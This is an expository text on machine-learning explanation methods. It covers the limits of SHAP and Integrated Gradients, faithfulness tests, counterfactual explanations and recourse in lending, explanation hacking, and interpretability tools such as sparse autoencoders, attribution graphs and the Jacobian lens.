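Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions from complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't safely be read as advice, though people often read them that way. A negative attribution for the number of accounts doesn't imply that having fewer would help, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the number is irrelevant.

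Suppose one lender scores people by their number of accounts alone, using h(a), and another uses −h(a). An applicant has six accounts, and the baseline is an empty file. Any complete method gives the accounts an attribution of 0 for both lenders, because h(6) and h(0) are both 0. But to raise her score, she should close an account if she applies to the first lender and open one if she applies to the second.

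The theorem generalises this example. Someone wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value. She has two possible responses in mind, g₀ and g₁, which might be rising and falling. She knows the attribution and may use any rule she likes to choose between them. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all the models that respond as g₀, that her rule chooses g₀. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all the models that respond as g₁, that it chooses g₁. For any complete and linear method,

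specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Choosing g₁ with probability τ by flipping a biased coin gives a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ, so she could do equally well without looking at the attribution.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes she is asking about. An empty file is such a baseline if she is asking about one account more or fewer than six. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous features, but they say the same argument works for features with more than a few separate values. Second, the possible models must include functions that respond in the chosen way near the case and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of a reasonable size can represent such functions.

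The proof works because the model's behaviour near the case does not limit its behaviour at the baseline. If the score depends on one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the score for the case minus the average score over the baseline. The first lender could keep h for everyone with at least one account, give an empty file any number of points, c, and join the two with a straight line. The attribution of six accounts would then be −c, but closing one of the six would still raise the score by one. The second lender could do the same with −h. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up separate functions of several features. Every attribution is therefore compatible with every response near the case, so no rule based on the attribution alone can reliably distinguish between two responses.

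Such mismatches can be common even among simple functions. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, with n at least 2 and a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of these functions. Someone who used the sign of the attribution to decide whether to raise or lower x would therefore be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

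### Experiments on eight datasets

The theorem leaves open whether networks trained on real data are easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on three image datasets and five tabular ones, including credit approvals, the origins of wines and the ages of abalone. They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 cases per network. To establish the correct answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether one could tell from the attributions which direction raised the output and whether the network was unusually sensitive to that feature.

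SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with average values as its baseline than with minimum values, but nobody could have predicted this without knowing a lot about the data and the network. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for the gradient to remain informative over a moderate distance.

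A later experiment on a language model also found that attributions indicate a feature's importance better than the direction of its effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 116 internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers link to recognisable ideas, and compared their attributions with the effects of altering them. In the simpler of two set-ups, attributions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction, the latter indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. This task differs from recourse, but the result is another reason not to treat the sign of an attribution as advice.

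### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem limits what a person can infer about nearby changes from the attributions of complete and linear methods. Sarpong and Commey summarise it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem does not show that the attributions are false. An attribution of 0 for six accounts is true as a comparison with an empty file, but it is a mistake to use it to predict the effect of closing one account.

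The inequality also describes the worst case over a rich class of models. If a model is known to be linear, the attributions describe its behaviour exactly. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes in any model that has one. The experiments cover eight datasets and fairly small networks, so they can't establish how often SHAP would mislead a particular bank, but they do show that the bank should check SHAP's attributions before telling customers to act on them.

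Checking is straightforward for someone who can run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. They consider how to find out whether an output is sensitive to a feature. If the feature can move by up to δ, a change of ε in the output counts as significant, and the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature, then n random queries detect sensitivity with probability at least

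1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five queries about a single feature already give a probability of 92%. For ten features together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. So a lender can check a handful of inputs thoroughly, but nobody can check all the pixels of a photograph in this way. A refused applicant usually can't run the lender's model at all.

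### An incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the correct test of faithfulness when tests conflict, because the requirement that an explanation accurately reflect the model is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation is supposed to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg had themselves called the requirement "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They proposed to complete it by asking whether the explanation is true in the causal sense in which people understand it.

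Shanklin and colleagues show that a test of faithfulness requires choosing inputs to compare with the case, a rule for judging the model's response to each comparison, and a way of combining the judgements into one number. They rewrite eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Infidelity, for instance, compares the case with altered copies, measures the squared error of the attribution's prediction for each, and averages the errors. Comprehensiveness compares the case with a single copy that has the selected features removed, and measures the fall in the model's score.

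Shanklin and colleagues consider two other reasons why tests might disagree. Researchers could have different ideas of what accuracy is, or they could be measuring the same thing with different amounts of error. Shanklin and colleagues reject the first because all eight tests check something about the model against the model's own scores. They reject the second because the tests would disagree even if everyone calculated them perfectly. The loan model supports this second argument, since its calculations are exact and the verdict still depends on the replacement values.

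Their other argument starts from the explanations themselves. If a lender gives "missed payments" as the reason for a refusal, it could mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment or that the missed payment was enough to cause it. For our applicant, both are false if we compare her with the best possible applicant and look at the decision instead of the score. She would still be refused with a clean record, and her sister got the loan despite a missed payment. "Accounts" is true in both senses, because she would have been approved with two accounts, and six accounts lead to a refusal however clean the record is. But these conclusions depend on our choice of the decision and of that comparison, and an applicant who reads "missed payments" can't know what the lender chose.

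### The case of adverse action notices

Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation's purpose, form and governing rules can justify some choices over others. Their example is the adverse action notice, in which a US lender must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. They examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues developed at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their predicted risk among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

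Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks possible notices of the same length exactly as one test of faithfulness would, although it does not look like such a test. The test replaces the values of groups of the applicant's factors with the reference applicant's values and checks whether the risk score falls further when the group contains more of the factors in the notice. One can then ask whether this test suits the purpose of the notice.

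They see good reasons to choose a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why someone was refused rather than approved, and it should show applicants where they fell short. The official interpretation of the rules also lists comparison with people at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their example uses an applicant at a favourable 75th percentile on every input, who may be well above the threshold.

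This narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it. In the loan model, a person with five accounts and a clean record scores exactly 1, and so does a person with three accounts and one missed payment. Compared with the first, our applicant loses one point for her accounts and two for the missed payment. Compared with the second, she loses three for her accounts and none for the missed payment. Both people only just got the loan, but the two comparisons give different principal reasons. The second comparison seems more useful to her because she can close three accounts but can't undo a missed payment.

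Shanklin and colleagues find Shapley values harder to justify when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy credit use together raise the risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice listing the top two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

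Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a lender imposes a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting just one changes nothing, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open which method to use, but they hold that a lender who uses Shapley values should explain why dividing responsibility matters more than pointing out the most useful corrections.

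### Tests that are wrong in any setting

Some disagreements about tests don't come from differences in purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg reject ratings by people, comparison with human answers and improvements in users' decisions as evidence of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues' framework requires every test to use the model's own scores, which excludes at least the first two when they ignore the model. A saliency map that stays the same after someone randomises the network's weights is also hard to defend by appealing to its purpose.

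Another common test requires similar inputs with similar outputs to have similar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions that researchers rely on, and note that it is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. The loan model suggests that the test can be unreliable even for disproving it. Two applicants with clean records, one with one account and the other with three, have similar files and scores of 2 and 3. But another account would raise the first applicant's score by two points and lower the second's by one. Correct local explanations for the two applicants therefore have to differ, and the test would count that difference as evidence against their faithfulness.

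The harder cases are tests that do examine the model but give erratic results. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, whom Shanklin and colleagues quote, concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues reply that reliability is a separate matter, since a test can consistently measure the wrong thing. That is true, but a test's purpose can't always justify the choice of replacement. Replacing an applicant's accounts with two accounts instead of none tests something different, and someone can justify testing it. But if a network responds unpredictably to a photograph with a black square in it, that response is a poor measure of what the square covered, whatever the test is for. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement can be a matter of purpose in one setting and a source of error in another.

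Choosing the test to suit the setting also carries a risk, because the lender usually describes the setting. If several tests are defensible, the lender can choose the one that favours the reasons it wants to give. Publishing the test and its justification, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, would let a regulator object, but only if the regulator has enough access to the model to try the other tests.

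Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be strictly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and must leave something out. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still calls validating such measures an open problem.

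## Counterfactual explanations that tell people what to change

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that people can't safely read an attribution as advice. An applicant who wants to know what to change can instead ask for a counterfactual explanation, which states what differences in her file would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a borrower with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted him with £45,000. The bank can tell him this without describing how its model works, and it can check the statement by running the model on the changed file. This avoids most disputes about faithfulness. But a refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and someone has to choose among them.

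### Searching for the nearest input

Wachter and colleagues turn the usual training procedure around. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output reaches a chosen target. If x is the person's actual file and y′ is the output she wanted, the program looks for the file x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between the two files and λ determines how heavily a miss counts. In practice, the program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats this until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Starting from different random files can produce several different answers, which a lender could offer as alternatives.

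The result depends heavily on d, because there is no natural exchange rate between a pound of income and a year of employment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

A change of a given size then counts for less if the feature varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute changes instead of their squares also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

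They show how much the choice of distance matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they asked what would have led the network to predict an average grade. The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but with squared, unscaled differences the answers included races of 0.3 and −1.0. When they allowed only 0 and 1 for race, a student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed one of 8.4. With the MAD distance, the grade averages stayed the same and the answers became readable. The same student would have needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

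The two black students would have needed to have a higher exam score and to be white, which shows that the network's predictions depend on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students changed only their exam scores. Race may still have affected their predictions, because a counterfactual describes only some of the things that a decision depends on.

### The nearest approved file may be out of reach

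The loan model approves only seven different files, so we can compare all of them to our applicant's file, which has six accounts and one missed payment. Each difference of one account or one missed payment counts as one unit of distance.

| Open accounts | Missed payments | Score | Distance from her file | Can she reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
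| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | No |

Suppose a model refuses a loan to an applicant who has six accounts and one missed payment. The approved file nearest to hers has five accounts and no missed payments. She would have got the loan with one account fewer and a clean record, but she can't act on that explanation because she has already missed the payment. The nearest approved file she can reach has three accounts and one missed payment, so her recourse is to close three accounts.

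A program can find this recourse if it is set to treat missed payments as unchangeable, but it can also find it by accident. If the MAD is 3 for accounts and 1 for missed payments, the file with five accounts and a clean record is at a distance of 1/3 + 1, or about 1.33, while the one with three accounts and a missed payment is at a distance of 1. The applicant would then get useful advice only because the number of accounts happens to vary a lot among the lender's customers. If more than half of those customers have clean records, the MAD for missed payments is zero and the formula divides by zero.

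### The same search produces adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a different output, usually a wrong one. With pictures, the alteration is often too faint for a person to see. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that adversarial examples reveal a problem with counterfactual explanations of deep networks. Their argument can be set out as follows:

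1. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input for which the network gives a different output.
2. An adversarial example is also the nearest input for which the network gives a different output.
3. A statement about the borrower's income explains a decision, but a faint pattern of altered pixels does not.
4. This contrast doesn't come from the calculation, which is the same, or from the choice of distance, or from whether the altered input could exist.
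5. It must therefore come from what the changed numbers mean to people. An income means something to a borrower, but the redness of one pixel means almost nothing.
6. Deep networks mostly work on pixels, characters and other raw data.
7. Counterfactuals therefore can't explain such networks unless researchers find quantities inside them that mean something to people.

Step 4 is a reply to Wachter and colleagues, who had already conceded that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought that researchers on adversarial examples used unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many pixels, and that the altered pictures lay just outside the range of real pictures and so didn't describe a possible world. Browne and Swift answer the first point by citing Su and colleagues, who found that changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network give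 at least one other label. People can see this change, and it alters the fewest pixels possible, but it still doesn't tell them why the network chose the original label. Browne and Swift answer the second point by noting that adversarial pictures still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

Step 5 does not fully account for tables of named features, because a feature with a meaningful name can still be given an impossible value. Everyone understands what race and grade average mean, but a race of −1.0 and a grade average of 8.4 are impossible. The loan formula has the same problem. If the program may use any number, the nearest file with a score of 1 has six accounts and minus half a missed payment, at a distance of only 1.5. To exclude such answers, the program must search only files that could exist. Wachter and colleagues were therefore right that possibility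 matters, even if it doesn't explain the whole contrast.

Images raise a different objection, because patterns of pixels can mean something to people even if single pixels don't. Suppose a network classifies an image as a handwritten 3, and someone closes the two gaps on the left of the digit so that the network classifies it as an 8. Anyone can see what changed, although the network works on raw pixels and nobody has looked inside it. So step 7 is too strong. However, the search for the nearest input may never find this picture, because a scatter of faint noise that also changes the classification to 8 is likely to be nearer. Someone would have to restrict the search to changes that people recognise, and Browne and Swift could fairly reply that this brings meaning back in. The explanation does need meaning from some source, but that source need not be the network's hidden layers.

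One can also doubt step 3. If an engineer finds that altering one pixel changes the network's label from "building" to "car", she learns that the label doesn't depend only on what people see in the picture, which is rather important to know. Browne and Swift themselves say that a counterfactual about race explains a hiring decision even when it discredits the decision. There seems to be little reason to treat a counterfactual about a pixel entirely differently, though only an engineer would have much use for it.

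The shared formula also doesn't account for whether the new output is correct. A picture of a building still shows a building after one pixel is changed, so the new output "car" is wrong. But if the borrower's income really rises to £45,000, he may be more likely to repay, and approving him may be right. By this standard, a change that raises an applicant's score without making her more likely to repay is something like an adversarial example, even though the data is a table of named features.

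### Causal recourse

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such changes with a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A rejected candidate could get a master's degree, which would teach her a lot about software, or install a tool that publishes trivial code changes every day, which would raise her score without teaching her anything.

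To separate these cases, let L̂ be the model's decision and L the fact that it tries to predict, with 1 meaning "accept" and "qualified" respectively. Let do(a) mean that a person with file x carries out action a, and let the superscript p mark values after the action. The three main methods all look for the cheapest change, but under different conditions:

- A counterfactual explanation requires L̂(x′) = 1. The model must accept the changed file.
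- Causal recourse, which Karimi and colleagues developed, requires P(L̂(Xᵖ) = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t. The model must accept the person with at least probability t after the action and all its side effects.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse requires P(Lᵖ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t. The person must become qualified with at least probability t.

Side effects matter because changing one fact often changes others. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job raises his income but resets his length of employment to zero, so the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise instead, both increase, and he may need a smaller raise than the counterfactual stated. Similarly, if paying off three accounts leaves our loan applicant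 short of money and she misses another payment, she will have three accounts left, two missed payments and a score of −1.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causes because they considered accurate causal models very hard to build and to explain to the public, and because they wanted people to be able to use counterfactuals to check their files for mistakes. Treating the entries as independent is sensible when looking for mistakes, since a clerk who mistypes someone's income doesn't change her length of employment. It isn't sensible when giving advice, but causal recourse requires knowing how the features affect one another. The version tailored to an individual needs the equations that link the features. A less accurate version needs only a diagram of causes and effects, and relies on average effects for groups of similar people.

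Under the loan formula, closing three accounts raises our applicant's score by three points, whether or not her finances improve. She may become less likely to default if she has to repay three debts to close the accounts, but closing three credit cards that she never uses would leave her finances the same.

### How long recourse stays valid

Lenders often retrain their models, and the advice they have given can affect the new model. For example, if many job candidates inflate their GitHub activity, it no longer indicates skill, and the next model may ignore it. König and colleagues simulated this in five artificial settings and one based on data about college grades, retraining each model on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of these people fell by nearly 80% if they had followed ordinary counterfactuals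 or causal recourse. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates did not change in any setting. The results show how badly advice can fail, but not how often it does, because the researchers set the effort required for each change so that the first two methods would recommend changing a symptom of being qualified rather than a cause.

Advice to make a real improvement can also fail. König and colleagues imagine job candidates with a hidden trait, autonomy, that is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Half the candidates have a degree. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, and so is every qualified candidate without one. The company interviews anyone who, judging by their file, has at least a 50% chance of being qualified. This includes people with a degree, because 55% of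 them are qualified.

The company rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and their autonomy is at most 0.55. It advises them to get a degree. When they reapply with one, only those with autonomy above 0.45 are qualified, about 18% of them. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, the share of qualified people among all those with a degree falls to about 43%. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people whom the old model would have accepted. The degree made some people qualified, but the company had recommended it to a group that was unusually unlikely to qualify. The example is artificial, and König and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, for instance if the hidden traits take new, independent values before people reapply.

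Recourse can also stop working even if the model isn't retrained. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose circumstances change while they carry out the advice, for example because of inflation. In our loan example, the applicant might need a year to close three accounts and might open a new one during that year, which would leave her with four accounts and a score of 0.

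One remedy is to build in a safety margin, such as recommending that someone raise her income by $1,000 when $100 would be enough today. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, there is a trend and a delay that would make the advice fail. Asking for new advice after finishing doesn't solve the problem either, because following the new advice also takes time. De Toni and colleagues propose forecasting the range of situations the person might be in when she finishes, and looking for an action that would work in all of them. In their simulations this was more resilient to trends, but it depends on a good forecast.

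Neither group followed real applicants or measured how much money and time they spent following the advice. Barocas and colleagues had called for such research, particularly long-term data on how earlier applicants went from refusal to approval. Without such data, we don't know how long recourse typically stays valid in practice.

Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. If our applicant closed three accounts, the lender would have to approve her even if it had since changed its model. The lender would then bear the risk of retraining instead of her, and would have a good reason to recommend only changes that make people more likely to repay. But the promise would not protect her if she missed another payment in the meantime, unless it covered that too.

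### The lender's hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations rely on easily overlooked assumptions. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, which fails for a man whose new job resets his length of employment to zero. Another is that the training data show how changes in different features compare. With one lender's data, $5,000 of income may count as much as a year of employment, while with a competitor's data it takes $10,000. The same applicant could therefore get different advice from the two lenders, and neither ratio reflects how hard the changes would be for her. For example, one person can close an account with a phone call, while another has to repay a large debt first.

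Lenders also tend to ignore the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay just because a lender prefers longer employment. And if a lender advises an applicant to earn more and owe less but doesn't mention length of employment, she may change jobs to follow the advice and then be refused because she hasn't been in the new job long enough, which she didn't know mattered.

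These explanations also assume that moving in the recommended direction always helps, which isn't true in the loan model. Our applicant's score is 0 if she closes two accounts, and also if she closes five. Only closing three or four works, so she needs to know how many to close. Finally, many explanations treat a loan as simply approved or denied, although lenders also set the interest rate. An applicant who learns how to qualify for a loan at a high rate may still not know how to get a lower one.

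All these choices give the lender power over the people it advises. It could, for example, base its advice on the interest rate that brings it the most profit. To choose well for an applicant, it would need to know about her health, family and plans, which she may reasonably not want to share. The lender could instead offer her many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, and let her choose. Lenders are reluctant to do this because, with enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model. In our small example, someone could work out the lender's entire decision rule from the seven approved files.

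Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's legal duty to act in a client's interest. The duty seems more promising than disclosure for people who couldn't judge the method even if they knew it, though a lender would have to serve the interests of someone it has just refused.

### Explanation hacking

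A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, warn that companies can search through these until they find one that suits them. They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers keep adjusting their data or analysis until a result becomes statistically significant. Each counterfactual may be true, but the applicant doesn't see the ones the company discarded.

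Their main example is a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan. The bank would have approved it if he were five to ten years younger, or if he had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year. If his age carried the most weight but the bank mentions only debt and income, it gives him something to work on but hides the main reason, which he might have wanted to challenge. Barocas and colleagues similarly worried that looking for the features that are easiest to change could conceal that a decision depended largely on race.

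Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object that advice can shift responsibility onto the person who receives it. They imagine a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer used illegal, flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had removed their books and furniture from the walls and installed fountains there. The tenants could even do this in their next flat, but the landlord's statement would be an absurd explanation of the fire.

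They therefore want companies to always explain the core reasons for a decision, even if nobody can act on them. Companies could still offer recourse, but should call it a recommendation rather than an explanation. To limit hacking, researchers should publicly record their methods and assumptions in advance and stick to them, even when the results don't suit the recipient.

One objection is that if all the counterfactuals are true, none of them can be *the* reason. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that true reasons can still differ in importance. That is plausible for the 65-year-old, because in that example age weighed most by stipulation. The reply is harder to apply to the loan model, where the core reason depends on the baseline, so a lender could hack that too. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that they have not worked out how to find core reasons, and that counterfactual methods may be unsuitable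 for finding them.

Selecting among true counterfactuals isn't always hacking. Leaving out those that require changes the applicant can't make, for example, serves her purpose. Selection becomes a problem when the lender does it for its own benefit and she has no way of noticing. Recording the method in advance would stop a lender from picking a convenient counterfactual for each applicant, but the lender could still try several methods on old applications first and register the one with the most convenient results.

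Giving the applicant both kinds of statement would help her more than either alone. If the lender only tells her to close three accounts, she may not realise that missed payments count, and one more missed payment would lead to another refusal. If it adds that she would have been approved with five accounts and a clean record, she also learns that without the missed payment she could have qualified by closing just one account.

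## Explanations from inside the network

A counterfactual explanation shows which files a model would approve, but not how the model reaches its decisions. Browne and Swift thought that explaining networks that work on pixels and characters required finding quantities inside them that mean something to people. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such quantities. They record a network's activations, which are the numbers its units output for a given input, and try to work out what these numbers represent and how one leads to another.

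This is easy for the loan model, which has only three units. For our applicant, they do the following.

| Unit | Meaning | Activation | Output weight | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a) | Open accounts | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| ReLU(a − 2) | Accounts beyond two | 4 | −3 | −12 |
| ReLU(m) | Missed payments | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The contributions add up to her score of −2. To check that the second unit matters, someone can set it to zero and leave the others alone. This change, which researchers call an intervention, raises the score to 10, so the unit does matter. But the intervention also puts the model in a state that no file could produce. The unit counts accounts beyond two, so it can't be zero for someone with six accounts, and no real applicant can score more than 4.

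### Why single units seldom stand for single ideas

In large networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated ideas, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition. As *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) summarises this hypothesis, a network represents more ideas than it has units by giving each idea a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many units.

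Two units can represent three concepts. Suppose a lender's network reads applicants' letters, and one layer has to record whether a letter mentions divorce, illness or job loss. The layer has two units with no ReLU applied to them, so their activations can be negative.

| Idea | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 1 | 0 |
| Illness | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Job loss | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If we draw these patterns as arrows on paper, they point 120 degrees apart. Neither unit stands for a single idea. The first responds to all three ideas, and someone who looked only at that unit couldn't tell illness from job loss.

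The next layer can still recover the ideas. To detect illness, it multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the pattern for illness, adds up the products and applies a ReLU. If a letter mentions only illness, the result is 1 for illness and 0 for the other two. If a letter mentions both divorce and illness, the network adds the two patterns and gets (0.5, 0.87), and the next layer detects both ideas at half strength. If a letter mentions all three, the patterns cancel out, and the activations are the same as for a letter that mentions none.

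Superposition works well only if ideas rarely occur together. Most ideas are absent from most texts, so a large network could store far more ideas than it has units without much confusion. But researchers can't find ideas stored this way by examining one unit at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find these directions. It takes the activations x of one layer and expresses them as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

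x ≈ x̂ = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ.

Each dⱼ is a direction, zⱼ is how strongly it is present, and b is a constant. The directions are the internal features that researchers hope to recognise. The autoencoder calculates each zⱼ from x with a weighted sum followed by a ReLU or a similar function, so none is negative. Training looks for the weights and directions that minimise

E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ],

where E is the average over many texts. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the zⱼ to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer versions instead fix how many internal features may be active at once. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues train autoencoders that decompose the 2,304 activations of a layer into 73,728 internal features, of which between 80 and 320 are typically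 active.

The training procedure doesn't name the internal features, so people or another language model examine the texts in which each feature is most active and describe what those texts have in common. Early autoencoders found internal features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among others.

The three ideas in our example show why these need not be the ideas that the network uses. Suppose many letters mention both divorce and illness. The autoencoder can express (0.5, 0.87) as one part divorce and one part illness, which adds 2λ to the second term. If it has a spare internal feature, it can instead give the combination its own direction. The reconstruction is just as exact and adds only λ, so training favours the combined internal feature, even though the next layer reads divorce and illness separately.

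### From internal features to a graph

An explanation of a decision also has to show how internal features affect one another and the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers at Anthropic do this for a language model by building a "replacement model". In it, a cross-layer transcoder replaces the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a language model that most resemble the loan model. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of the part it replaces instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to several later layers.

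For a given prompt, the researchers hold fixed the pattern by which the model moves information between words. The influence of one internal feature on another is then an activation multiplied by a weight, like the 4 × −3 in the loan model. A program keeps the strongest of these connections and draws them as an attribution graph, which runs from the input tokens to the output. Researchers use the graph to form a hypothesis about the circuit, the part of the network that accounts for some behaviour. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they test the hypothesis by intervening in the original.

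*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. In one example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It could have associated Dallas directly with Austin, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, internal features for Dallas activate internal features for Texas. The word "capital" activates other features that make the model more likely to name a capital, and these and the Texas features together lead to "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes.

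To test the step through Texas, the researchers suppressed the internal features for Texas and activated those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the representation of Texas had played no part in the original answer, replacing it with that of California should not have produced California's capital.

Such examples are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs, they report, capture only a small part of the mechanism. At that rate, a lender that had to explain every refusal this way would have no good explanation for most of them.

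### Reading the words a model might say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a simpler tool to look for intermediate steps. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in an intermediate layer affects the last layer, averaged over many texts. If h_ℓ,t is the list of activations in layer ℓ at token t, the lens for that layer is

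J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where t′ is the same token or a later one, and the average covers positions in 1,000 texts. This is the gradient again, but between layers instead of from input to output. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

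In one example, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate fact, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The top answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

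Swapping the animals could have worked only because the direction for "ant" already contains a little of the answer "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals worked about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. In an arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 likewise reached the top of the list before the answer, 49.

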